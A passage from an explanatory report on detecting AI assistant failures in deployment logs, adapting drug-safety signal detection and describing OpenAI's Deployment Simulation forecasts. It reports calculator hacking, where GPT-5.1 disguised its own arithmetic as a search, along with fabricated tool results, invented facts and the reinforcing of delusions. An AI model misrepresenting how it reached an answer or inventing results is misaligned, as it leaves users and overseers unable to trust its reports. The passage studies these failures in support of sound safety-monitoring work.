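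The correction divides by this number, so a weak judge magnifies any mistake in the assumptions. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same judge accuracy figures for both models made the better model appear worse, with apparently high confidence. Using the same figures for every user group could likewise make a well-served group appear badly served.

#### How many conversations people need to label

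Measuring the judge's accuracy separately in each group is the most direct solution, but it requires a very large number of human labels when failures are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge that had correctly classified 61 of 70 positive examples and 91 of 94 negative ones. With only 94 negative examples, the judge's true specificity could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The study also applied the correction to a type of material that wasn't among the examples, and acknowledged that this relied on a plausible but untested assumption.

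Even 1,000 harmless conversations would not measure the judge's specificity precisely enough to estimate the rate of a failure as rare as 1 in 1,000. If the judge wrongly flagged ten of them, its specificity could be between about 98.2% and 99.5%, and the corrected rate could be between zero and about 0.6%. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 labelled conversations.

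Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge estimates a rate more precisely than having people label the same number of random conversations. By their formula, a judge that is 99% accurate on both failures and harmless conversations is more precise only when the failure rate is between about 1% and 99%. For rarer failures, people's time is better spent checking what the judge flagged.

In the example above, people who read all 1,089 flagged conversations would confirm 90 failures. They would also need to read a random sample of unflagged conversations to see what the judge had missed. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain no failures, in which case the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 300 failures among the 98,911 unflagged conversations. The true rate would therefore be between roughly 0.09% and 0.39%. That range is wide, but it doesn't depend on the judge being equally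 accurate for every group.

### Stratified sampling and reweighting

Checking flagged and unflagged conversations separately is an example of stratified sampling. The analyst divides the traffic into parts called strata, takes a sample of a chosen size from each, and weights the results by each part's share of the traffic:

overall rate = (share of stratum 1 × its rate) + (share of stratum 2 × its rate) + …

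For instance, an analyst could read 2,000 conversations from a group that supplies 0.1% of traffic and 2,000 from everyone else. If there are 100 failures in the group's sample and none in the other, the unweighted failure rate is 2.5%. Weighting each sample by its share of traffic gives 0.001 × 5%, or 0.005%, which is 500 times lower.

This design estimates the group's rate well but the overall rate poorly. By the rule of three, the rate among everyone else could be as high as 0.15%, which would make the overall rate about 30 times the estimate. Estimating the overall rate well would require a much larger sample from everyone else.

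Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for very rare dangers but leave it to future work. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a random sample of a million. It might appear in a sample that deliberately includes more risky conversations, and the weights would then correct for the oversampling. This would work only if they could predict which conversations are risky, which is hardest for unanticipated failures.

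#### What reweighting can't repair

Analysts can also weight the data after collecting it. Suppose that 80% of the people who donate their chats are under 30, but only 40% of all users are. If 1% of the younger donors and 3% of the older ones experienced a failure, the raw rate is 1.4%. Weighting each age group by its share of all users raises the estimate to 2.2%.

Weighting by age assumes that donors resemble other users of the same age. If people who are ashamed of their conversations refuse to donate, the estimate will be wrong at every age, and weighting by age won't correct it. Weighting for shame would require knowing how ashamed the people who didn't donate are.

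Weighting also can't represent people who aren't in the data. OpenAI could give more weight to the developers in its ChatGPT sample, but their ChatGPT conversations wouldn't show what Codex does when it has access to someone's files.

Very large weights can also make an estimate depend too heavily on a few people. If three of 82 donors were over 60, but a fifth of all users were, each of the three would determine almost 7% of the weighted result, so one unusual person could noticeably change it. Analysts should report how many people each group's rate is based on, and avoid publishing a rate when that number is tiny.

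Finally, the analyst needs to know each group's real share of traffic. Providers may know how much of their traffic comes from Codex, but nobody has a reliable count of users in crisis. If the analyst estimates that share with a classifier, the classifier's errors will affect the weights just as a judge's errors affect a failure rate.

### Estimating how much remains undiscovered

Coders often stop reading when they no longer find new kinds of failure, but they rarely estimate how much they may have missed. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War offers such an estimate:

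chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / total failures

Suppose people have coded 400 failures from a group's conversations, and 12 of them are the only examples of their type. We can then estimate that about 3% (12/400) of further failures will be of types nobody has seen yet.

If the analyst had found the same 400 failures in a random order, the chance that the last one was the only example of its type would be 12 in 400. The next failure should have about the same chance of being a new type.

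The 3% is a share of failures, not conversations. If 5% of the group's conversations contain a failure, and each contains only one, about 0.15% of conversations would contain a new type, so an analyst would expect to read roughly 670 more conversations to find one. This estimate can help a team decide whether to keep reading, but it doesn't account for severity, and a new type could be much worse than the 400 failures already found.

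Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the same estimate for deciding when software is ready to release. The estimate, which they describe as an upper bound, is one only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 50 encounters, the average estimate was 8.1% and the average true value was 7.7%, but the estimate was too low in 43% of the simulated samples.

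The mathematical guarantees for a few hundred cases are weak. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes one that would put the true figure in the example within about 26 percentage points of the estimate, with 95% confidence. The error is usually much smaller, but a team that needed the same guarantee with a margin of 3 points would have to code nearly 30,000 failures.

#### When the estimate breaks down

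The estimate needs a count of how often people encounter each type of failure. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that public lists of software bugs don't provide this, because most bugs have a single entry however many people they affect. A list of AI failures that keeps one memorable example of each type would have the same problem. Every type would appear once, so the formula would wrongly predict that every further failure will be of a new type.

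Repeats from the same person cause the opposite error. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) analyses a sequence in which every item appears several times in a row before a new one begins. If each item is equally likely to appear two or three times, the next item is new about 40% of the time. But with 400 observations the formula gives at most 0.5%, because almost nothing appears exactly once.

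Something similar could happen if each user encountered their own unusual failure two or three times. The analyst would think the search was almost complete, though the next user could easily reveal a new type of failure. Counting each type only once per user prevents this mistake.

The estimate also depends on how finely the coders divide failures into types. If they put every false statement under one code, few types will appear only once, and the estimate will be low. Separate codes for invented sources, invented tool results and invented memories would probably raise it. A type that neither the judge nor the coders can recognise won't affect the estimate.

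The estimate applies only while the sampling stays the same. If the analyst finds 400 failures by searching for angry users, the 3% applies to further failures among angry users, not to failures that users don't notice. A new model, judge or user group requires a new count. For a small group, the 400 failures must come from that group's own conversations, since 400 failures from general traffic might include none of the types that affect the group.

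## Testing whether one group is affected more than others

A failure that occurs in 5% of one group's conversations may be just as common in everyone else's, so analysts have to compare groups to find out whether it is related to the group. Drug regulators face a similar problem when they ask whether a side effect is linked to one drug or is just as common with the rest, and they have developed ways to answer that question from incomplete data.

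### How drug regulators find unexpected side effects

Clinical trials are too small to reveal every rare side effect, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. Reporting is mostly voluntary for doctors and patients but mandatory for manufacturers. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs one of the largest databases, EudraVigilance. It received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025 about medicines already in use, according to the EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

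The reports don't show how many people took a drug without any trouble, so regulators can't calculate how often a side effect occurs. Instead, they use disproportionality analysis, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention the side effect with the share for all other drugs. In an example from the EMA's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), 15 of 100 reports about one drug mention nausea, compared with 5,000 of 100,000 reports about all other drugs. The shares are 15% and 5%, so nausea is three times as common in the reports about that drug.

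The calculation uses four counts:

| | Reports of the side effect | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc

The two ratios are almost equal when the side effect makes up a small part of the reports. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (Rothman, Lanes and Sacks, 2004) argues for the odds ratio. One advantage is that the ROR equals the true ratio of risks if the other side effects are equally common with every drug and people report everything equally readily. Under those conditions, b / d shows how much people use this drug relative to the rest.

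A high ratio can be an accident, so analysts also calculate a chi-squared statistic, which grows as chance becomes a less plausible explanation:

chi-squared = (ad − bc)² × (a + b + c + d) / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

If the drug and the side effect are unrelated, and the counts are reasonably large, this exceeds 4 about 5% of the time.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, turned these numbers into a screening rule. A drug and a side effect form a signal if there are at least three cases, the PRR is at least 2 and chi-squared is at least 4. They applied the rule to UK reports on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the disease being treated, and the remaining 17% (about 82 signals) needed further evaluation.

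The EMA adopted similar thresholds but called them empirical and said no universal standard existed. In 2025 the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals from EudraVigilance and other sources, such as medical journals, and closed 74.4% as not validated. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, including some from national regulators, and 26 led to new warnings or other changes in the product information.

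The method has found real dangers, some in particular groups of patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) credits a refined version with detecting seizures in young children after a flu vaccine in 2010–11. The method was also used to compare two thyroid drugs that doctors had used interchangeably in children for more than 60 years. Reports of severe liver injury were much more prominent for one, propylthiouracil, especially in patients aged 17 or under.

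### The same calculation with conversation logs

To use the method on deployment logs, an analyst can put a user group in place of the drug and a type of failure in place of the side effect. Suppose that coders or an AI judge have found 10,000 failures, 400 of them in one group's conversations:

| | Failures of type X | Other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 60 | 9,540 | 9,600 |

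Type X makes up 3% of the group's failures and 0.625% of everyone else's, so the PRR is 4.8. The ROR is 4.9 and chi-squared is 30.3. The 95% confidence interval for the PRR, calculated with the EMA's formula, is 2.6 to 8.8. Type X easily meets the rule of Evans and colleagues, so it is a signal.

Disproportionality analysis requires someone to have already defined failure type X, by reading conversations or naming a cluster. It can still show that a failure people had dismissed as minor and scattered is concentrated in a group where nobody expected it.

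The 12 cases should also come from 12 different people. The EMA counts each case once, even if the patient took several drugs or had several side effects. If one user had nine of the 12 conversations, at most four people in the group were affected. A judge that wrongly flags X more often in this group could also produce the same signal as a real difference.

#### What a log adds

A PRR of 4.8 means that X makes up 4.8 times as large a share of the group's failures as of other users' failures. People in the group may not encounter X 4.8 times as often, because the share could also be high if they have few failures of other kinds. Drug regulators often can't tell from their reports which is the case, but an AI developer can count all the conversations, including those where nothing went wrong.

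Suppose everyone else's 9,600 failures came from 960,000 conversations, a failure rate of 1%. X then occurs in 6.25 of every 100,000 of those conversations. The table shows three possibilities for the group, all with the same 400 failures and PRR.

| Conversations from the group | Share with any failure | Cases of X per 100,000 | Compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.2% | 6 | 0.96 times |
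| 40,000 | 1% | 30 | 4.8 times |
| 20,000 | 2% | 60 | 9.6 times |

If the group had 200,000 conversations, it isn't affected more than others. If it had 20,000, the PRR understates the difference by half, because the group has twice as many failures of every kind per conversation. Analysts with complete logs should therefore compare rates per conversation. The PRR is mainly useful to people who have only the failures, such as an outside researcher who has collected complaints.

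A group's PRR also depends on the problems other groups have. Suppose a second group has a severe problem with X, which adds 400 cases to the "everyone else" row. X now makes up 4.6% of that row, and the first group's PRR drops from 4.8 to 0.65, although nothing about that group has changed. Drug regulators call this masking. Comparing rates per conversation doesn't remove it, but comparing the first group with several others separately would reveal it.

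### Small counts

Ratios are least reliable for rare failures in small groups. In the table above, X accounts for 72 of 10,000 failures, so if it were spread evenly, the group's 400 failures would include 2.88 cases of X. The group actually had 12, a ratio of about 4.2. For a much rarer combination of failure and group, with an expected count of 0.01, a single case would give a ratio of 100, but one case is very weak evidence.

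Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls a ratio towards 1 when it rests on few cases. A simple version adds one half to both the observed and the expected count before dividing:

| Observed | Expected | Ratio | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 2.88 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 120 | 28.8 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The single case falls from far above the others to below them. The ratio based on 120 cases hardly moves.

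Adding one half is a somewhat arbitrary choice. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) recommends estimating the adjustment from the data, using a method called empirical Bayes. The paper deals with tables of millions of drug and side-effect combinations, most of which have one report or none. The method estimates how much the true ratios vary across the whole table, then treats each true ratio as a draw from that distribution. If most true ratios are close to 1, the method pulls an extreme observed ratio toward 1 unless many cases support it. In the FDA's version, a combination with a single report gets a score close to 1 even if its raw ratio is 10,000.

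Shrinkage prevents many false alarms, but it also delays real ones and doesn't account for severity. A single reply that encourages suicide deserves attention whatever its score. The EMA similarly has separate methods for especially serious events. An analyst could list the types of failure that someone must always read, however few there are, and use scores to rank the rest.

### Ten thousand comparisons

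An analyst looking for unexpected problems will test many groups for many types of failure. With 50 groups and 200 types, there are 10,000 combinations. Even if no group were affected more than any other, testing each combination at the 5% level would produce about 500 false alarms (10,000 × 0.05). Requiring at least three cases would remove some of them, but the analyst would still have a long list of chance results with a few real problems among them.

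The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A difference in any combination then counts only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 200,000 tries. This keeps the probability of even one false alarm below 5%.

Type X fails the correction when its probability is calculated exactly, although it would pass easily on its chi-squared value. A chi-squared of 30.3 normally corresponds to odds of about 1 in 27 million, but chi-squared is a poor approximation when the expected count is below about five. The exact chance of 12 or more cases in the group is roughly 1 in 40,000. That is strong evidence if the analyst tested only X, but 10,000 similar comparisons would produce about 0.25 results this extreme by chance, so X could still be an accident.

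Bonferroni is stricter than a search for leads needs to be, because following up a few false signals costs little compared with missing a dangerous failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of signals that are false. The analyst ranks the combinations from the strongest evidence to the weakest. With a limit of 5%, the result ranked k must have a probability under chance of at most

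(k / 10,000) × 0.05.

The analyst finds the lowest-ranked result that meets its limit, then accepts that result and every result ranked above it. If X ranked tenth, its limit would be 1 in 20,000 and it would pass. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics using Japanese reports, added this procedure to the rule of Evans and colleagues.

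Shrinkage also helps, because many of the most extreme ratios in a large table come from tiny counts. DuMouchel (2012) gives this as a reason to use shrinkage when comparing side effects across groups of patients after a trial has ended.

Developers with plenty of data can instead search the logs of half the users for signals and test only those signals in the other half. If the search finds 30 signals, each needs a p-value below about 1 in 600 instead of 1 in 200,000. Developers should split the data by user, since otherwise one unusual person could create a signal in the first half and confirm it in the second. However, a small group may have too few cases in either half.

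User groups also overlap. A software developer who writes in Vietnamese and uses the assistant every day belongs to at least three groups, and a few strange conversations with that person could cause each group to be flagged. Analysts should check whether several flags come from the same conversations before treating them as separate discoveries.

### Testing reports as they arrive

An analyst who reruns an ordinary test every week as reports accumulate becomes increasingly likely to get a false alarm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that an organisation can check after every report without this problem.

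The test is designed for a database to which people report their own bad experiences. It requires data on which groups each reporter belongs to and each group's share of all users. It checks whether any group's share of the reports is more than β (beta) times its share of the users.

#### How the betting version works

They tried several versions and favour one that works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether the next report will come from that group. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to make money unless the group is over-represented by more than β.

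Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, so the test checks whether the group supplies more than 20% of reports. In a simplified version with a fixed stake, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group supplies exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. A gambler in a game like this has at most a 10% chance of turning $1 into $10, however long the game lasts. Reaching $10 is therefore good evidence that the group's share is higher than 20%.

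With 29 groups, the gambler has to reach $290 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 10%. This is another Bonferroni correction, but it requires fewer extra reports than one might expect, because the gambler's money grows exponentially when the group is over-represented. If half of the reports came from the group, the gambler would typically reach $10 after about 13 reports and $290 after about 31. Reaching the threshold for 10,000 combinations would take about 63 reports.

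#### From reports to harm

Some groups may simply report more readily than others. Dai and colleagues handle this by splitting over-representation into two parts:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is how often the group is harmed compared with the average user. Relative reporting is how many reports the group makes per actual harm, again compared with the average. If relative reporting is at most b, then

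relative risk ≥ β / b.

Suppose the test finds that a group is over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75. If we assume that no group reports harm more than 25% more readily than average, the relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so members of the group experience harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

We can't determine b from the reports. A value of 1.25 could be far too low for AI assistants. In Potts and Sudhof's WildChat data, for example, failures were about five times as likely to be visible with the most skilled users as with the least skilled. If a group reports three times as readily as average, an over-representation of 1.75 guarantees a relative risk of only 0.58, so the group could be harmed less than others. Developers could estimate b by finding the failures in a random sample of a group's conversations and counting how many the users had reported.

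#### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tested the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β at 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. When the researchers shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of them.

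This is encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance which side effect to examine. In practice, somebody would first have had to suspect myocarditis, probably from doctors' case reports. A search over hundreds of side effects would have taken somewhat longer and might have raised other alarms. The researchers also had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated, because the government data reported age and sex separately.

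The mortgage experiment was harder. It used 2019 data on about 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused a loan. The harm was being refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and the researchersTested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The data contained no reports of harm, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting, ranging from the most favourable, in which people with healthy ratios were most likely to report, to the least favourable, in which they were least likely to.

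| Reporting pattern | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the first group flagged | Reports needed at β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy finances report most | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 |
| Everyone refused reports | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 |
| Healthy finances report least | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 |

These are averages for the betting test over 100 random orders. The test found groups that really were treated worse, even when many reports came from people who had not suffered the harm. But small increases in β made it far slower, so Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low β and raising it over time. A faster version was less reliable. In one setting, the first group it flagged had an average true relative risk of only 1.05.

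#### Why the test is slow for small groups

If two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the test finds the larger one first. In the simplified betting game with 29 groups, a group that makes up 10% of users and 50% of reports triggers an alarm after about 31 reports. A group that makes up 0.1% of users and 0.5% of reports is also over-represented fivefold, but it would take about 3,900 reports to trigger an alarm.

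The number of reports from the group is similar in both cases, at roughly 15 to 20. The wait is long because the organisation collects thousands of reports from everyone else in the meantime. It can shorten the wait by inviting reports from the small group, but this would also make the group over-represented. The mortgage experiment avoided this problem by dropping groups with less than 0.1% of applicants.

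### Asking people to report

The test assumes that a reporting system exists. *Aggregated Individual Reporting*, the 2026 paper by Dai and colleagues that also describes the complaints about GPT-4o, argues for creating such systems for AI. People who believe a particular AI system has harmed them would submit reports, an administrator would look for patterns, and certain patterns would lead to action, such as withdrawing a model. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outsider such as a regulator. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system for AI in mainstream use.

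Existing systems often neglect to look for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from these findings. US vaccine regulators, by contrast, watch for side effects that appear unusually often.

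Reports can also come from people who never used the system. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone who reports that a model has spent two weeks calling their partner a "chosen one". The partner may be delighted with the model, so searching the log for complaints would find nothing.

Volunteers can also reveal which groups are worst affected. In a Mozilla study of YouTube, people used a browser extension to report videos they regretted watching, and the problem was most serious for non-English speakers. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its recommendations because of the study. An outside administrator may only be able to apply pressure, while a developer that runs its own system can fix the problem or quietly ignore it.

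#### Medical scribes

Dai, Huang and colleagues tried a simple version in a large US hospital system (*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, 2025). An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. The researchers studied 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors, who could comment on each draft in the app. They grouped the comments with a clustering algorithm, removed those unrelated to safety, and clustered the remaining 390 again.

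The largest cluster (72 comments, 18.5%) was about medication. The scribe had misspelled drug names, recorded wrong doses, and left out details of how patients should gradually reduce a drug. Other comments described invented diagnoses or statements attributed to the wrong person. Respondents to a separate survey raised similar concerns, though some doctors thought the scribe reduced mistakes because they no longer had to type while listening.

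The study also shows how a comparison between groups could mislead. Sleep medicine had its own cluster of 67 comments, which a disproportionality test might well have flagged. But the cluster seems to reflect one sleep specialist who commented a lot. Only 55 doctors left any comments, and one of them wrote 151 of the original 467. The data aren't enough to tell whether the scribe is worse at sleep medicine or this doctor was more diligent than the others.

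The comments also don't show how often the scribe makes mistakes, because fewer than 1% of appointments had a comment and many doctors probably corrected errors without mentioning them. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the results as signals that problems exist. A hospital could learn more by comparing the scribe's drafts with the final signed notes, including those of the 415 doctors who never commented. The edits would show which specialties correct the scribe most, although doctors also edit for style and may miss some errors.

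### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Under-reporting affects both drug safety monitoring and any search of logs that relies on complaints, but it doesn't necessarily distort the PRR. If every group complains about one failure in 100, whatever the type, the PRR is the same on average as it would be with complete reporting. The PRR is distorted when a group complains unusually often about one kind of failure.

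Publicity can cause this. The EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that news about an unfounded safety concern can increase reports. With AI, publicity can also change the conversations themselves. The users who provoked GPT-4o in April 2025 created real failures that would not otherwise have happened. Counting failures in a random sample of conversations avoids the bias in who complains, but the count would still be inflated by failures that users provoked because of the publicity.

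A drug also stays much the same for years. The EMA notes that routine analysis assumes the link between a drug and a side effect is constant over time. That is a poor assumption for an assistant whose developer may change the model or its instructions within days. If an analyst pools a year of logs, a failure that one version introduced last week will barely affect the ratio. The closest equivalent in medicine is a manufacturing fault, which the EMA suggests detecting through sudden changes in the number of reports. Analysts can likewise compare versions, or restart the sequential test with each release, but a small group may produce only a few cases before the next release.

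Groups can also differ in how long their conversations are. Even if a rare failure is equally likely in every reply, a group whose conversations are ten times as long as everyone else's will encounter it about ten times as often per conversation. In that case, comparing rates per reply would show that the model doesn't treat the group's members differently. If the rate per reply also rose during long conversations, the developer would need to fix how the model handles them, and the fix would help users in every group.

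Differences in what people say are harder to remove. An assistant's reply depends on everything the user has written, whereas a pill contains the same drug whatever the patient says. People in crisis may encounter a failure more often because they discuss medication more, because they write in a way that invites agreement, or because the model has inferred that they are ill. These explanations need different fixes, and we can't use a ratio to tell them apart. Evans and colleagues faced a simpler version of this problem, since 13% of their signals probably came from patients' illnesses rather than the drugs.

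Analysts can narrow the possibilities by comparing people who discussed the same subject, with the same model version, in conversations of similar length. The EMA reports that analysing subgroups separately works better than a single overall comparison in large international databases, but perhaps not in small ones. For example, dividing the 12 cases of type X among three model versions and two ranges of length would leave an average of two cases in each comparison, fewer than the three that Evans and colleagues required.

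## Confirming a failure and turning it into a test

A high failure rate in one group could have several causes besides how the model treats that group, so the rate alone doesn't establish the cause. Matching conversations by subject and length helps rule out other causes, but it soon leaves too few cases to compare. An analyst can instead give a model the same conversations again with one thing changed and see whether the failure changes too. These conversations can later be used to test new models.

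### Rival explanations

Suppose an assistant often agrees with people who mention bipolar disorder and say they no longer need their medication. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | How it could produce the signal | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The group asks different things | Its members discuss medication more, and the assistant would agree with anyone | Remove the diagnosis but keep the request |
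| Users steer the model | They argue until it gives in | Present the request without the earlier argument |
| The judge errs | It mistakes sympathy for agreement | Have people read the replies without knowing which group or model they came from |
| The product changed | New system instructions made the assistant more agreeable | Run the same model with the old and new instructions |

Scoring errors can look just like a fault in the model. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's low score on a test for hateful content and found that it came from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

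Steering is harder to separate from the model's own behaviour. In the Stanford logs, Mehta and colleagues found that users and chatbots influenced each other, so it may be impossible to say that one of them caused a long exchange to go wrong.

### Replaying a conversation

A conversation prefix is a real conversation cut off after a user message, so that a model can write the next reply. An analyst can give the same prefix to two models, or give one model two versions that differ only in what the user reveals. This resembles stopping and restarting a drug to see whether a rash goes away and comes back, but it doesn't expose a user to the failure again.

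For example, an analyst could take 200 prefixes in which the user mentions bipolar disorder, delete the diagnosis from a copy of each, and have the same model reply to both versions. These invented results show how to compare them:

| | Failure without the diagnosis | No failure without the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Failure with the diagnosis | 8 | 22 |
| No failure with the diagnosis | 4 | 166 |

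The model fails on 30 of the original prefixes and 12 of the edited ones. Only the 26 pairs with different outcomes help show whether the diagnosis matters. In 22 of them the model fails only on the original prefix, and in 4 it fails only on the edited one. If the diagnosis made no difference, the failure in each of these pairs would be equally likely to occur on either prefix, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,900 tries.

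The edit may not remove every trace of the diagnosis, because the assistant's earlier replies may already reflect it. Prefixes that mention it only in the last message avoid this problem. Deleting any detail could change the reply, so the analyst should also try deleting an irrelevant one, such as the user's occupation, and compare the results. Replies to the same prefix also vary at random, so it helps to generate several for each.

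If the model fails equally often without the diagnosis, the failure is still real. It affects the group more because of what its members ask, and the developer should fix it for everyone.

### How OpenAI simulates a release

OpenAI replays conversations on a much larger scale to predict how a new model will behave. Williams and colleagues call the method Deployment Simulation and describe five steps:

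1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to each message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the AI judge's instructions for each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
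5. After the release, apply the same judges to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The judges looked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven covered forbidden content, such as harassment or help with self-harm. The others included inventing facts, asking for needless confirmation and falsely claiming to work in the background.

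The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. None of them looked at the real results until the next day, so they made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, although the model was already in use.

The researchers found two errors after seeing the results. Correcting them made the simulation look worse relative to the other methods, and they reported only the corrected comparison.

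#### How good the forecasts were

Among the 13 cases of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 (92%). OpenAI's set of hard prompts, which had drawn bad replies from earlier models, gave the right direction in seven (54%).

Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they could not predict a change because they drew no extremist replies from any of the models. Without extremism, the simulation would score nine out of ten and the hard prompts seven. Counting small changes also narrows the gap, with the simulation scoring 20 out of 27 and the hard prompts 16.

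Across all 20 categories and three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

The simulation came closer than that simple assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but it had no significant advantage overall (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in three of the nine that changed less. A developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change a lot, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

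OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
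| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. It also predicted that emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions would fall slightly, but both rose. These are two of the categories that matter most to people in crisis, so a developer that relied on the forecast would have been wrongly reassured.

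### Calculator hacking and the search for new failures

In calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 did arithmetic in its web browser but presented it as a search, so the model misrepresented how it got the answer even when the answer was correct. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as a model settling on an unintended solution that earns a high reward in training. Calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in GPT-5.1.

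A replay can reveal such a failure even if the older model never behaved that way, because the new model writes the replies. The researchers ran their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking before release. They already knew about the problem by then, so this is weaker evidence than discovering it before release would have been.

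A failure counts as new only if it fits no existing category under rules the researchers set in advance. If the researchers approve the failure, they write a judge for it and count how often it occurs. Williams and colleagues do not explain how the automated search chooses its candidates, so outsiders can't easily tell which failures it would miss.

Knowing about calculator hacking did not make its rate easy to predict. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

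To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own real conversations. Because the model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, any large difference had to come from the conditions of the replay. They found these conditions caused most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfectly realistic replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they say they have since fixed it.

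#### Replaying work that involves tools

Realistic tests are especially difficult to build for coding agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. An unreleased model could do real damage if it repeated a task on live systems, but without access to them it can't get real results from its commands. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services. GPT-5.4 tried to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model worked without any of these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

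A different judge might spot differences that GPT-5.4 missed, since GPT-5.4 also imitated the tools. The method also needs a copy of the user's files, which OpenAI had for its employees but may not have for outside developers.

#### Whether models recognise a replay

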